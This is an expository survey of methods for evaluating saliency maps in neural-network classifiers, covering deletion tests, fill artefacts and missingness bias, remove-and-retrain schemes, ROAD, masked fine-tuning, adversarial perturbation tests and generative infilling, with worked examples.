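To measure how large the artefact can be, Jain and colleagues cut 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50, they removed a patch by painting it black. The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

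When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this skew missingness bias. Lost evidence can't easily explain it, because a network that only lacked evidence for "flatworm" should predict some other soft-bodied animal. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

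Filling with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel did not reduce the bias. Blurring and very large patches both reduced it. However, blurring removes less information, since people could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over.

The bias was strong enough to make a deletion test useless. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how many of a ResNet-50's predictions stayed the same. They used LIME maps made for that ResNet-50, for a copy trained from a different random start and for a vision transformer, along with random maps. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. The LIME maps may be partly responsible, because LIME also hides regions with a fill. When Jain and colleagues made LIME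 maps with eight different fill colours, the top regions agreed hardly more than random choices would.

A vision transformer lets an experimenter remove patches without filling the gaps. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The experimenter can drop the removed patches' tokens before those layers, so no black edges or crossword-like pattern appear. When patches were removed this way, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the categories, and those that changed usually moved to a related category, such as from flatworm to sea slug. The deletion test also began to distinguish between the saliency maps. Deleting patches in the order given by the transformer's own LIME maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by the order from a retrained copy's maps. The orders from the ResNet's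 maps and the random maps had little effect.

This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out pixels for the transformer, which still had much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the network, so it isn't available to someone who needs to explain a ResNet. Dropping tokens also introduces some distribution shift for a transformer that always received the full set in training.

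Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that transformers have the problem as well. Theirs correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer to "healthy" while the tumour was still in plain view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each category before and after masking:

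bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the frequency of category c on intact images and q_c its frequency on masked ones. If a classifier calls half of the intact scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. This measure picks up only changes in the totals. If masking turned half the tumour predictions into "healthy" and half the healthy predictions into "tumour", the totals would stay the same and the bias would be zero. It can also overstate the problem, because some random masks cover the tumour, and then "healthy" is a reasonable answer.

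Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b, fitted so that predictions on masked images match those on the intact ones. On one of their three sets of medical images, this lowered missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling with the mean colour lowered it to 0.097, and blocking the masked patches inside the transformer, as Jain and colleagues recommend, lowered it only to 0.150. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the network's output.

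That conclusion holds for the overall skew towards one category, but it is doubtful for the part of the artefact that decides which map ranks highest. The formula uses only the logits, not the arrangement of the holes. If it adds a constant for each share of the image removed, it shifts the logit curves of all the maps equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, instead discount unfamiliar images by multiplying the classifier's probability by an inlier score. The score is 1 for an image that resembles a known category as closely as the original does, and 0 for one that does so no better than a fully grey image. This makes sense when the concern is that the classifier will be overconfident about an unfamiliar image, as in RISE or an insertion test. In a deletion curve, however, a map that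 produced less familiar images would appear to have removed more evidence, because the discounted probability would be lower.

### Eleven fills

If the artefact were small, changing the fill would alter the scores but leave the order of the maps much as it was. Picard and colleagues checked this on a larger scale than anyone before them. They tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the first deletion experiment and 14,000 explanations for the wider comparison. Their 11 fills included:

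- single colours, namely black, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, and the mean colour of the image itself;
- random noise, either uniform or bell-shaped;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- versions of the image with either the strengths or the positions of its component waves scrambled.

On the ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed a lot from one fill to another. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, tested with 6,000 explanations and nine fills. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the transformer.

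Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion, even though these results favour it. They applied their nearest-neighbour measure of unfamiliarity at each step of both tests. About 80% of the insertion score came from very unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from the early steps, where the images were still close to the originals. The 80% figure seems to be the cut-off they chose for marking where the bulk of a score accumulates, so it is better taken as a description than as a precise measurement.

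The shapes of the curves explain the difference. For a good map, most of the area under the deletion curve comes from images close to the original, while the area under the insertion curve is spread over nearly the whole run, including the long stretch when much of the image is still fill. Picard and colleagues think this is also why insertion rankings change so little with the fill. Insertion starts from a wholly artificial image, and whatever the fill, the maps that score well are those that get back to an image like the network's training data in the fewest steps. On this account, the fills agree because they share a problem, so their agreement isn't evidence that the ranking is right.

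The gap between two deletion curves decides which map ranks higher, and it can build up at different points in the run from the area under either curve. This may partly explain why deletion is so unstable even if most of its score comes from familiar images. In the four-region example, 47% of map A's deletion area comes from the first quarter of the run, but only 23% of the gap between maps A and B does. The rest of the gap comes from later images, which contain more fill.

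Picard and colleagues want a fill that removes information and keeps the image familiar, but none of the existing fills did both. The fills that lowered the network's logits most also moved the images furthest from their known neighbours. Some of this trade-off may come from their measure of removal, which treats a fall in the logits as a sign of lost information. The logits can also fall because the image is unfamiliar, even when no information is lost, and the deletion test has the same confound.

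They also gave the network images made entirely of fill, which look blank to a person. A neutral fill should produce nearly equal scores for all categories, but with most of the fills the network confidently predicted particular categories.

Their own fill is specific to each network. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. They fix the strengths r at the average for the dataset and search for phases φ that minimise

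‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r e^{iφ} ) ) ‖².

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and f_ℓ gives the network's values just before its last layer. If those values are all zero, the logits are just the last layer's constants, so the image contributes nothing to any category's score. The resulting images differ widely between networks. This fill gave a better compromise than the other ten or so, removing more information while staying closer to the training images.

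Picard and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image. The requirement also applies to a whole image of fill, whereas a deletion test inserts pieces of it into a photograph. A network's response isn't additive, so a piece of a neutral image can have an effect when it is next to half a husky. Even the complete image may not be very familiar, because its distance from the nearest training image is only as small as the smallest set of internal values that any training image produces. A better compromise between the two measures also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of maps is correct.

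### The linear-model proofs

The appendix to Picard and colleagues' paper contains the proofs of their two linear-model results and shows how the sign error in the one about noise arose. Suppose there are d regions and u_i is the region removed at step i. A change made at step 1 stays in the image for all d steps, a change made at step 2 for d − 1 steps, and so on. With a black fill, the sum of the scores over the run is

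d·f(x) − Σ_i (d − i + 1) w_{u_i} x_{u_i}.

This is smallest when the largest products w·x come first, which agrees with their result. The printed proof omits the minus sign, but its conclusion is also the opposite of what its formula implies, so the two errors cancel.

With the added noise, which averages ½, the expected sum is

d·f(x) + ½ Σ_i (d − i + 1) w_{u_i}.

This time there is no minus sign to drop, so nothing cancels the second error. The sum is smallest when the smallest weights are removed first. With weights of 3, 1 and 2, removing them from largest to smallest puts the score 1.5, 2.5 and 3 above its starting value at successive steps, a total of 7. Removing them from smallest to largest puts it 0.5, 1.5 and 3 above, a total of 5.

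The experiments don't depend on this proof. Their uniform-noise fill differs from the noise in the proof because it replaces the pixels instead of being added to them. The average replacement is then ½, and the best order follows w(x − ½). This is the effect w(x − r) from the three-region example with r = ½, so the best order still depends on the fill.

### A combined score

Blücher and colleagues had found the same instability a little earlier and thought they could fix it. They built 40 versions of the deletion test from five fills, four region sizes and two ResNet50 networks, and used each to rank a handful of saliency methods on 100 photographs. They got 17 different rankings when they deleted the most relevant regions first, and 23 when they deleted the least relevant first. With the most relevant regions deleted first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when they filled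 the regions with patches from random training images, but last when they used a diffusion model, which generates plausible content. Both results reversed when they deleted the least relevant regions first.

To compare the versions, they deleted regions at random and took the area under the curve for the original category, which they call the R-OMS score. They treat a high score to mean that the network copes well with the altered images. The fill affected this score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces. Patches from other training images scored badly, although every pixel in them was natural, because they did not match the rest of the picture. The two ResNet50 networks also differed, with the one trained by a more elaborate procedure staying confident even when flat patches covered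 much of the image.

However, a fill could also get a high R-OMS score by barely changing the picture. The score measures how much of the original class is still available to the network, so a high score is desirable only if the fill has actually deleted the region.

The cure combines both deletion orders. Let R be the area for random deletion, M the area when the most relevant regions go first, and L the area when the least relevant go first. A good map makes M smaller than R and L larger than R. Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements:

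(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M.

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. Samek and colleagues had already described this formula, the area between the two curves, and *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) had used it as its measure of fidelity. When both orders use the same fill, this area also equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

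Blücher and colleagues added a reason to expect the combined score to be stable. Suppose a harsh fill makes R only 0.1. Probabilities can't go below zero, so even a perfect map can improve on random deletion by at most 0.1 when the most relevant regions go first, and the curves for good and bad maps bunch together near zero. In the reverse order, a map can improve on random deletion by up to 0.9. A gentle fill with R at 0.9 swaps these limits. The combined score has a maximum of 1 in both cases and uses whichever order has room to separate the maps.

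This worked fairly well in their experiment, where the 40 versions produced only 7 different rankings and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. But when Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 10 fills and 12 saliency methods, the ranking still depended on the fill, and they found the score no more stable than deletion or insertion alone. They attribute the earlier success to that experiment's lack of fills that remove a lot of information.

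That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The earlier study did include patches from training images, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. Twelve methods can also be reordered in far more ways than a handful can, especially if several have similar scores. The combined score accounts for the floor and the ceiling, which should help with any set of maps. But it cannot remove an artefact that depends on the arrangement of the holes, because the most and least relevant regions of an image lie in different places and leave holes of different shapes.

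### When a map and its test share a fill

In the corrected linear result, the best order for a test with fill r follows w(x − r), which is exactly what an occlusion map made with the same fill computes. A map built by blacking out regions therefore has an advantage over maps built in other ways when the test also blacks out regions.

Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this in a comparison on 1,000 photographs. Integrated gradients with a blurred reference did well in deletion tests, especially when the test also blurred the pixels. They wondered whether a noise reference would likewise do better in a test that used noise, but did not run that test.

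Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage of a matching fill directly, using Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many sets of other regions. They made maps with each of four fills and tested every map with all four. The table shows how far each map's combined score fell below that of the map whose fill matched the test.

| Fill used to make the map | Test: mean colour | Test: patches from training images | Test: a colour from the same image | Test: painted in from surrounding pixels |
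|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Patches from training images | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| A colour from the same image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Painted in from surrounding pixels | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The matching map won three of the four tests and lost the other by a very small margin. Blücher and colleagues find the results reassuring, because even the worst Shapley map in the last test scored 0.40, ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35. The choice of fill did not change which method ranked higher there, but it could in closer comparisons, since a mismatch lowered the score by up to 0.07. PredDiff, an occlusion method that needs less computation, scored 0.33 with the matching fill, only 0.02 behind layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses no fill.

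Using the same fill for the map and the test can be appropriate. If a map is meant to show what each region contributes compared with black, a test with black fill checks exactly that, and the map should do well. The circularity becomes harmful when the same artefact affects both the map and the test. Suppose blacking out region 1 lowers the model's score by 3, all from lost evidence, while blacking out region 2 lowers it by 5, with 1 from lost evidence and 4 from an artefact. The occlusion map ranks region 2 first. The deletion test measures the same two drops, so it favours this map over one that correctly ranks region 1 first.

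The same suspicion applies to the vision transformer that passed Jain and colleagues' test, because they dropped tokens both to make its LIME maps and to test them. But the maps from the retrained copy, which served as a control, were made the same way and did worse than the transformer's own, so the shared removal method can't be the whole reason for the result.

*BEE*, by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, uses this dependence to adapt the explanation to the evaluation metric by searching over reference images. This is a sensible way to get a high score, but the score is no longer independent evidence that the reference was a good choice. Testing the map with a fill that wasn't used to make it would be a stricter check. Even then, a poor result would need careful interpretation, because the correct ranking can change with the fill, as it did in the three-region example.

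## Retraining on deleted images, and tests that avoid it

If a classifier gives unreliable scores for filled images because it never saw any, an experimenter can train it on some. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An ordinary deletion test alters only the test images, but ROAR alters the training images too:

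1. Train a network on the original images and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the pixels that each map ranks highest, say the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

Low accuracy supports the map because it suggests that the deleted pixels held the useful information. The new network was trained on images containing the fill, so the fill alone should no longer lower its accuracy.

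Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of making a saliency map, using ResNet-50 networks and photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They deleted 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting.

The original network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for a retrained network to classify most of the photographs, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

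The table shows part of their results for saliency maps on ImageNet. The new network receives only a tenth of the pixels in both columns. A good map should give low accuracy when its top 90% is deleted and high accuracy when only its top 10% is kept.

| How the pixels are ranked | Top 90% deleted | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
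| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that blocks negative signals passing back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did no better than a random order in the deletion test. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

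Hooker and colleagues reported that the three basic methods (gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random at every share deleted. This slightly overstates their results, because guided backpropagation narrowly beat random at 10% on all three collections. The right-hand column is a bigger reason for doubt, because all three basic methods beat the random order there and VarGrad did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the version of the test in that column because it separated the methods poorly.

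### A different network

The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network the maps were meant to explain. Jain and colleagues call the retrained network a surrogate and warn that conclusions drawn from it might not hold for the original. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

An example with two redundant cues shows the problem. Suppose half the images in a collection show huskies and half show wolves. Every husky wears a collar and has snow behind it, and no wolf has either. The first network uses only the snow to tell them apart. Assume also that the fill leaves no trace of what it replaced.

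| What the map highlights, and the test deletes | Accuracy of the first network | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50% | 100% |
| Collar | 100% | 100% |
| Snow and collar | 50% | 50% |

With the snow deleted, the first network classifies every animal as a wolf, but a retrained network learns to use the collar and classifies every animal correctly. ROAR therefore gives the correct map, which marks the snow, the same score as a map of the collar. It gives a higher score to a map of both, although the first network never used the collar.

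Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the network didn't use those pixels or the image contains the same information elsewhere. They expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop once the test has deleted every copy, which is why they test deleting several different shares of the pixels. In the example, however, accuracy stays at 100% and then drops to 50% whether the map ranks the snow first or the collar first. The curve shows that the cues are redundant, but not which of them the original network used.

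A test on artificial data, which Hooker and colleagues designed to show the value of retraining, runs into the same problem. Each example has 16 features:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10.

The label depends only on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features depend on z. The noise η affects all 16 features through d, and ε adds a little more noise to each. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 "uninformative" features first, as the worst possible map would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the ordinary test. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until they began deleting the informative features.

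But the first model did use those 12 features. Its least-squares weights are proportional to

a − d (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01),

which is generally not zero where a is zero. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and the model uses the 12 features to subtract it. Deleting them breaks the subtraction, so the fall in accuracy reflects something the model really relied on. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly finds that the other 12 are dispensable, but that is a fact about the data.

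*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) offers a stronger answer to the redundancy problem. It proposes Recursive ROAR, a test for text models that recomputes the importance of the remaining words after each round of deletion and retraining. In the husky example, the first round deletes the snow, and the retrained network relies on the collar. A good method then highlights the collar, so the second round deletes it and accuracy falls. Recursive ROAR is a reasonable way to choose between saliency methods, but it is less useful for auditing one particular network, because most of the maps it tests explain the retrained networks instead.

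Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of the "worse than random" result to negative scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the chosen category, but it can still be very informative and can even belong to the object. For example, if a patch of a husky's fur raises the husky logit by 1 and the wolf logit by 3, it lowers the probability of husky. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most negative pixels remain until last and a retrained network can learn from them.

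This would explain an odd result in the ImageNet table. Accuracy is 70.38% with the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest and 68.20% with the tenth it ranks lowest. Both are higher than with a random tenth, as one would expect if strongly positive and strongly negative pixels are both informative. In one example, Cai and colleagues ranked features by the absolute value of their scores and deleted the top 90%, which lowered accuracy to 6% below the level for random deletion.

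They prefer to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest. If the network is retrained in full, this test can't distinguish the two maps in the husky example, because a map of the snow and a map of the collar would both score 100%. Their most restricted version does better because it starts from the original network and adjusts only the last layer, so a map of the collar fails unless the earlier layers already detect collars. It also uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

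### Holes that reveal the class

A retrained network can often detect where the holes are, although the husky example assumed that the fill leaves no trace. The position of the holes can then reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test deletes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can predict the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

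They analyse the problem with mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits that A reveals about B. Let x′ be the filled image, C the class and M the mask, meaning the pattern of deleted pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixels give about the class when the mask is already known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask itself gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add when the filled image is already known.

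In the left-or-right example, with both answers equally common, the surviving pixels contain no information about the answer and the mask contains 1 bit. If the fill is a recognisable flat colour, the mask can be worked out from the image, so the third term is zero. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for a perfect score with the object gone. If the fill blends in completely, the mask can't be worked out from the image, so the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0.

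Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, to see how much real masks reveal. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. Another small network could tell pixels filled with the mean colour from original ones almost without error.

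Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in deleted pixels in a way that is harder to recognise. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the corner neighbours all 0.3, the new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the fill.

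Rong and colleagues ranked eight kinds of saliency map in two ways, by deleting the most relevant pixels first and by deleting the least relevant first. With a mean-colour fill and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The new fill also moved the smoothed version of integrated gradients from worst in its family to best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first.

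Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new fill. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. This also answers the main objection to ROAR, because the test scores the original network rather than a retrained one.

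The two orders could also agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring saliency maps before testing them adds no information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR performance close to Grad-CAM's.

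The tests reward blurred maps because these delete compact regions. Song and colleagues showed this with two deletion orders that ignore the classifier. Retraining on bird photographs with half of each image deleted gave 71.0% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed a single random rectangle. Wang and Wang had found the reverse in networks that were not retrained, where small scattered squares did more damage than large ones. A retrained network can presumably learn to fill in scattered holes from the surrounding pixels, but it can't recover a whole missing bird. ROAD's fill does much the same interpolation, which may be why the bias persists in ROAD.

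This also affects how to interpret Hooker and colleagues' best results. They noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Their random control also removed scattered pixels. Without a random rectangle as a harder control, it is unclear how much of the two methods' lead came from finding the right pixels and how much from deleting a single connected region.

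### Training the classifier to expect gaps

An experimenter can avoid retraining a network for every map by training a single network to handle inputs with missing pieces. Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed this for text classifiers in their 2021 paper, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They also question the usual complaint about deletion tests, that a fall in the score mixes lost evidence with an artefact of unfamiliar input. They argue that, for a given trained network, the score fell because the experimenter replaced some words, and that asking how far it would have fallen if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a different network.

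Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people misinterpret the result. People expect an explanation to show what a network has learned to treat as evidence. But the network has learned nothing about inputs unlike its training data, so its output on them depends on its random starting weights and on the prior, their term for choices the designer made before training.

They illustrate this with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol and subtracts the new score from the old one. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine its score. Suppose the classifier gives "good" a score of 0.95, and the symbol scores 0.90 with one set of starting weights and 0.20 with another. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, although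 both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

The remedy is to include masked texts in the classifier's training from the start. Hase and colleagues add to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words. If the remaining words carry no information about the label, the classifier can at best learn how common each label is, which is a sensible reference point for a deletion test.

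Across six text datasets, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) later reported that a similar procedure did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. All of these experiments used text, where language models have often already been trained with a mask symbol, so they don't show that the method would work as well on images.

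Explanations also scored worse on the new classifiers. On one dataset of questions about passages, the best set of words found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on the ordinary classifier and 31.6 on the new one. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary classifier's scores were too easy to achieve, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push a classifier's confidence to an extreme. Another possibility is that the new classifier relies on more cues. A husky classifier trained on many photographs with the snow hidden may learn to use collars as well, so removing the snow lowers its confidence less.

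The training therefore changes the classifier. This is fine if a developer deploys the new classifier, because the test and the explanation then concern the same network, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate evaluation network. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), that network trains on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked.

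Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, compromise by fine-tuning a copy of the original network on randomly masked inputs and using that copy to test every map. They also never delete more of an input than was masked during fine-tuning. If that limit is 10% of the image and a map highlights 40%, the test deletes random selections from the highlighted part, each covering at most 10% of the image.

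To check the test, they degraded a good explanation method with increasing amounts of random perturbation, so they knew the correct order of the resulting methods. Their test recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, text and time series. This is more direct evidence than agreement between two tests. The check may still miss the bias that Song and colleagues found, because random perturbation tends to make a map more scattered, and a test that only scored compact maps higher would also put the degraded methods in the right order.

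Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the test to the training more closely. They divide each photograph into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how far the logit falls. A map's score is the rank correlation between these 16 drops and its total saliency in each patch. Before the test, they fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch deleted from half of the images, so its training includes the same kind of image as the test. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, so the hole carries no information about the class, and I(M; C) is zero.

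Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way slightly raised its accuracy on intact images, from 76.12% to 76.92%. When the researchers deleted the patch whose removal hurt most, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97%. To check that the network had stayed similar to the original, they compared the probabilities the two versions gave to the correct category. These differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and a VGG-16, a network of a different design. The VGG-16 is a lenient comparison, and a ResNet-50 trained from another random start would have been a stricter one.

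They tested 23 methods. The best method that works on any network, a version of integrated gradients that starts from random noise, had a correlation of only 0.25 on the ResNet-50. SmoothGrad worsened every method they added it to. Ignoring the sign of the scores also hurt the better methods, although it had helped in ROAR. BagNet-33, a network built to be explainable, scored 0.797. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so deleting one patch at a time suits it well.

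The rankings hardly changed with the fill. Rankings for a black fill had a correlation of 0.99 with those for random noise and 0.96 with those for a blur, whereas Picard and colleagues found much less stability in ordinary deletion tests. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network separately for each fill, and a network that has often seen a fill in random places can learn to ignore it. The ranking without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking obtained with it. The network's unfamiliarity with the fill therefore had a moderate effect even with a single patch missing, enough to move class activation maps ahead of integrated gradients.

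This design's main limitation is that it can't detect redundancy. In the earlier example of two huskies, deleting one patch at a time shows no effect for either dog, so a map that highlights both gets no credit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore combinations of patches, and argue that any explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out.

### Changes too small to see

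Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid retraining the classifier by making a smaller change to the image. They raise or lower each pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. An adversarial attack uses the gradient to choose the direction for each pixel that most harms the classifier's answer. They then restore the pixels in the order the map ranks them and measure the area under the curve, as in an insertion test.

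They ran 16 kinds of map on 15 combinations of dataset and network, using ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays. As a check, they included random noise and an edge detector, which should rank last and second to last. In their test, both ranked where they should in all 15 combinations. In the ordinary deletion test, noise ranked last in only two combinations and the edge detector second to last in three. Their test's rankings also agreed better across combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion and 0.432 for insertion into a blurred image.

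SmoothGrad came first and the plain gradient second. Hooker and colleagues had found both no better than random, and Hesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made maps worse. These tests can hardly all be measuring the same property, and a linear classifier shows what the adversarial one measures. If the score is Σ w_i x_i, the attack moves each pixel against its weight by a small amount ε, so restoring pixel i raises the score by

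ε |w_i|.

The best order now depends only on the size of the gradient, not on the pixel's own value. The test therefore favours gradient maps, much as a test with black fill favours maps made by blacking out regions.

A classifier can therefore rely on a feature without being sensitive to small changes in it. Suppose a classifier's husky score is min(1, 2s), where s is the amount of snow in the photograph. At s = 1, lowering s by 1/255 leaves the score at 1, but removing the snow takes it to 0. The adversarial test suits someone who wants to know which pixels an attacker could exploit most easily, but a developer who suspects that the snow explains the label needs to know how removing the snow changes the score.

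Nieradzik and colleagues also argue that their images stay close to the training data, because the changes barely affect the distribution of colours and the curves rise smoothly. Restoring a pixel raised the probability or left it unchanged in 96.7% of steps. But the attack picks each change to lower the probability, so undoing it should usually raise the probability again, whichever map sets the order. Similar colours are also poor evidence that the images are familiar to the classifier. According to Nieradzik and colleagues, lowering every pixel by 1 has no effect on the output, but changes of the same size in the directions chosen by the attack altered the predicted category for 95.8% of the chest X-rays. The classifier is reacting to a pattern that people can't see and that ordinary photographs and X-rays don't contain.

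## Filling deleted regions with generated content

An experimenter who cannot change the classifier can instead use a generative model to fill the deleted region with plausible content. If the region covers part of a husky's flank, the model might fill it with more fur or part of a harness.

A region usually has many plausible contents, so the ideal version of this test averages over them:

score without S = E[ f(x with S set to r) ], with r drawn from p(r | the rest of x).

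Here p(r | the rest of x) is the probability of finding content r in region S, given everything outside it. Unlike a black or mean-colour fill, a fill drawn from p depends on the pixels outside S. If f is a probability and the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the average of f over these fills equals the probability of "husky" given only the pixels outside S. Nobody knows p for photographs, so a generative model has to approximate it, and researchers often draw one sample instead of averaging over many.

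### From making maps to testing them

Chang, Creager and colleagues used this average to make saliency maps in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). Their method, FIDO, drops pixels at random, fills the gaps with a generative model, and adjusts each pixel's chance of being dropped until it finds a small region that preserves the classifier's prediction.

Chang and colleagues ran an early deletion test with generated content, using 1,533 photographs and a ResNet. Maps made with a generative model needed fewer deletions to lower the classifier's log-odds by a given share than maps made with blur or noise. The best map used the same generator as the test, which they acknowledge may have helped it. But maps made with two other fills based on the surrounding pixels also beat the blur and noise maps, so the shared generator can't explain the whole result.

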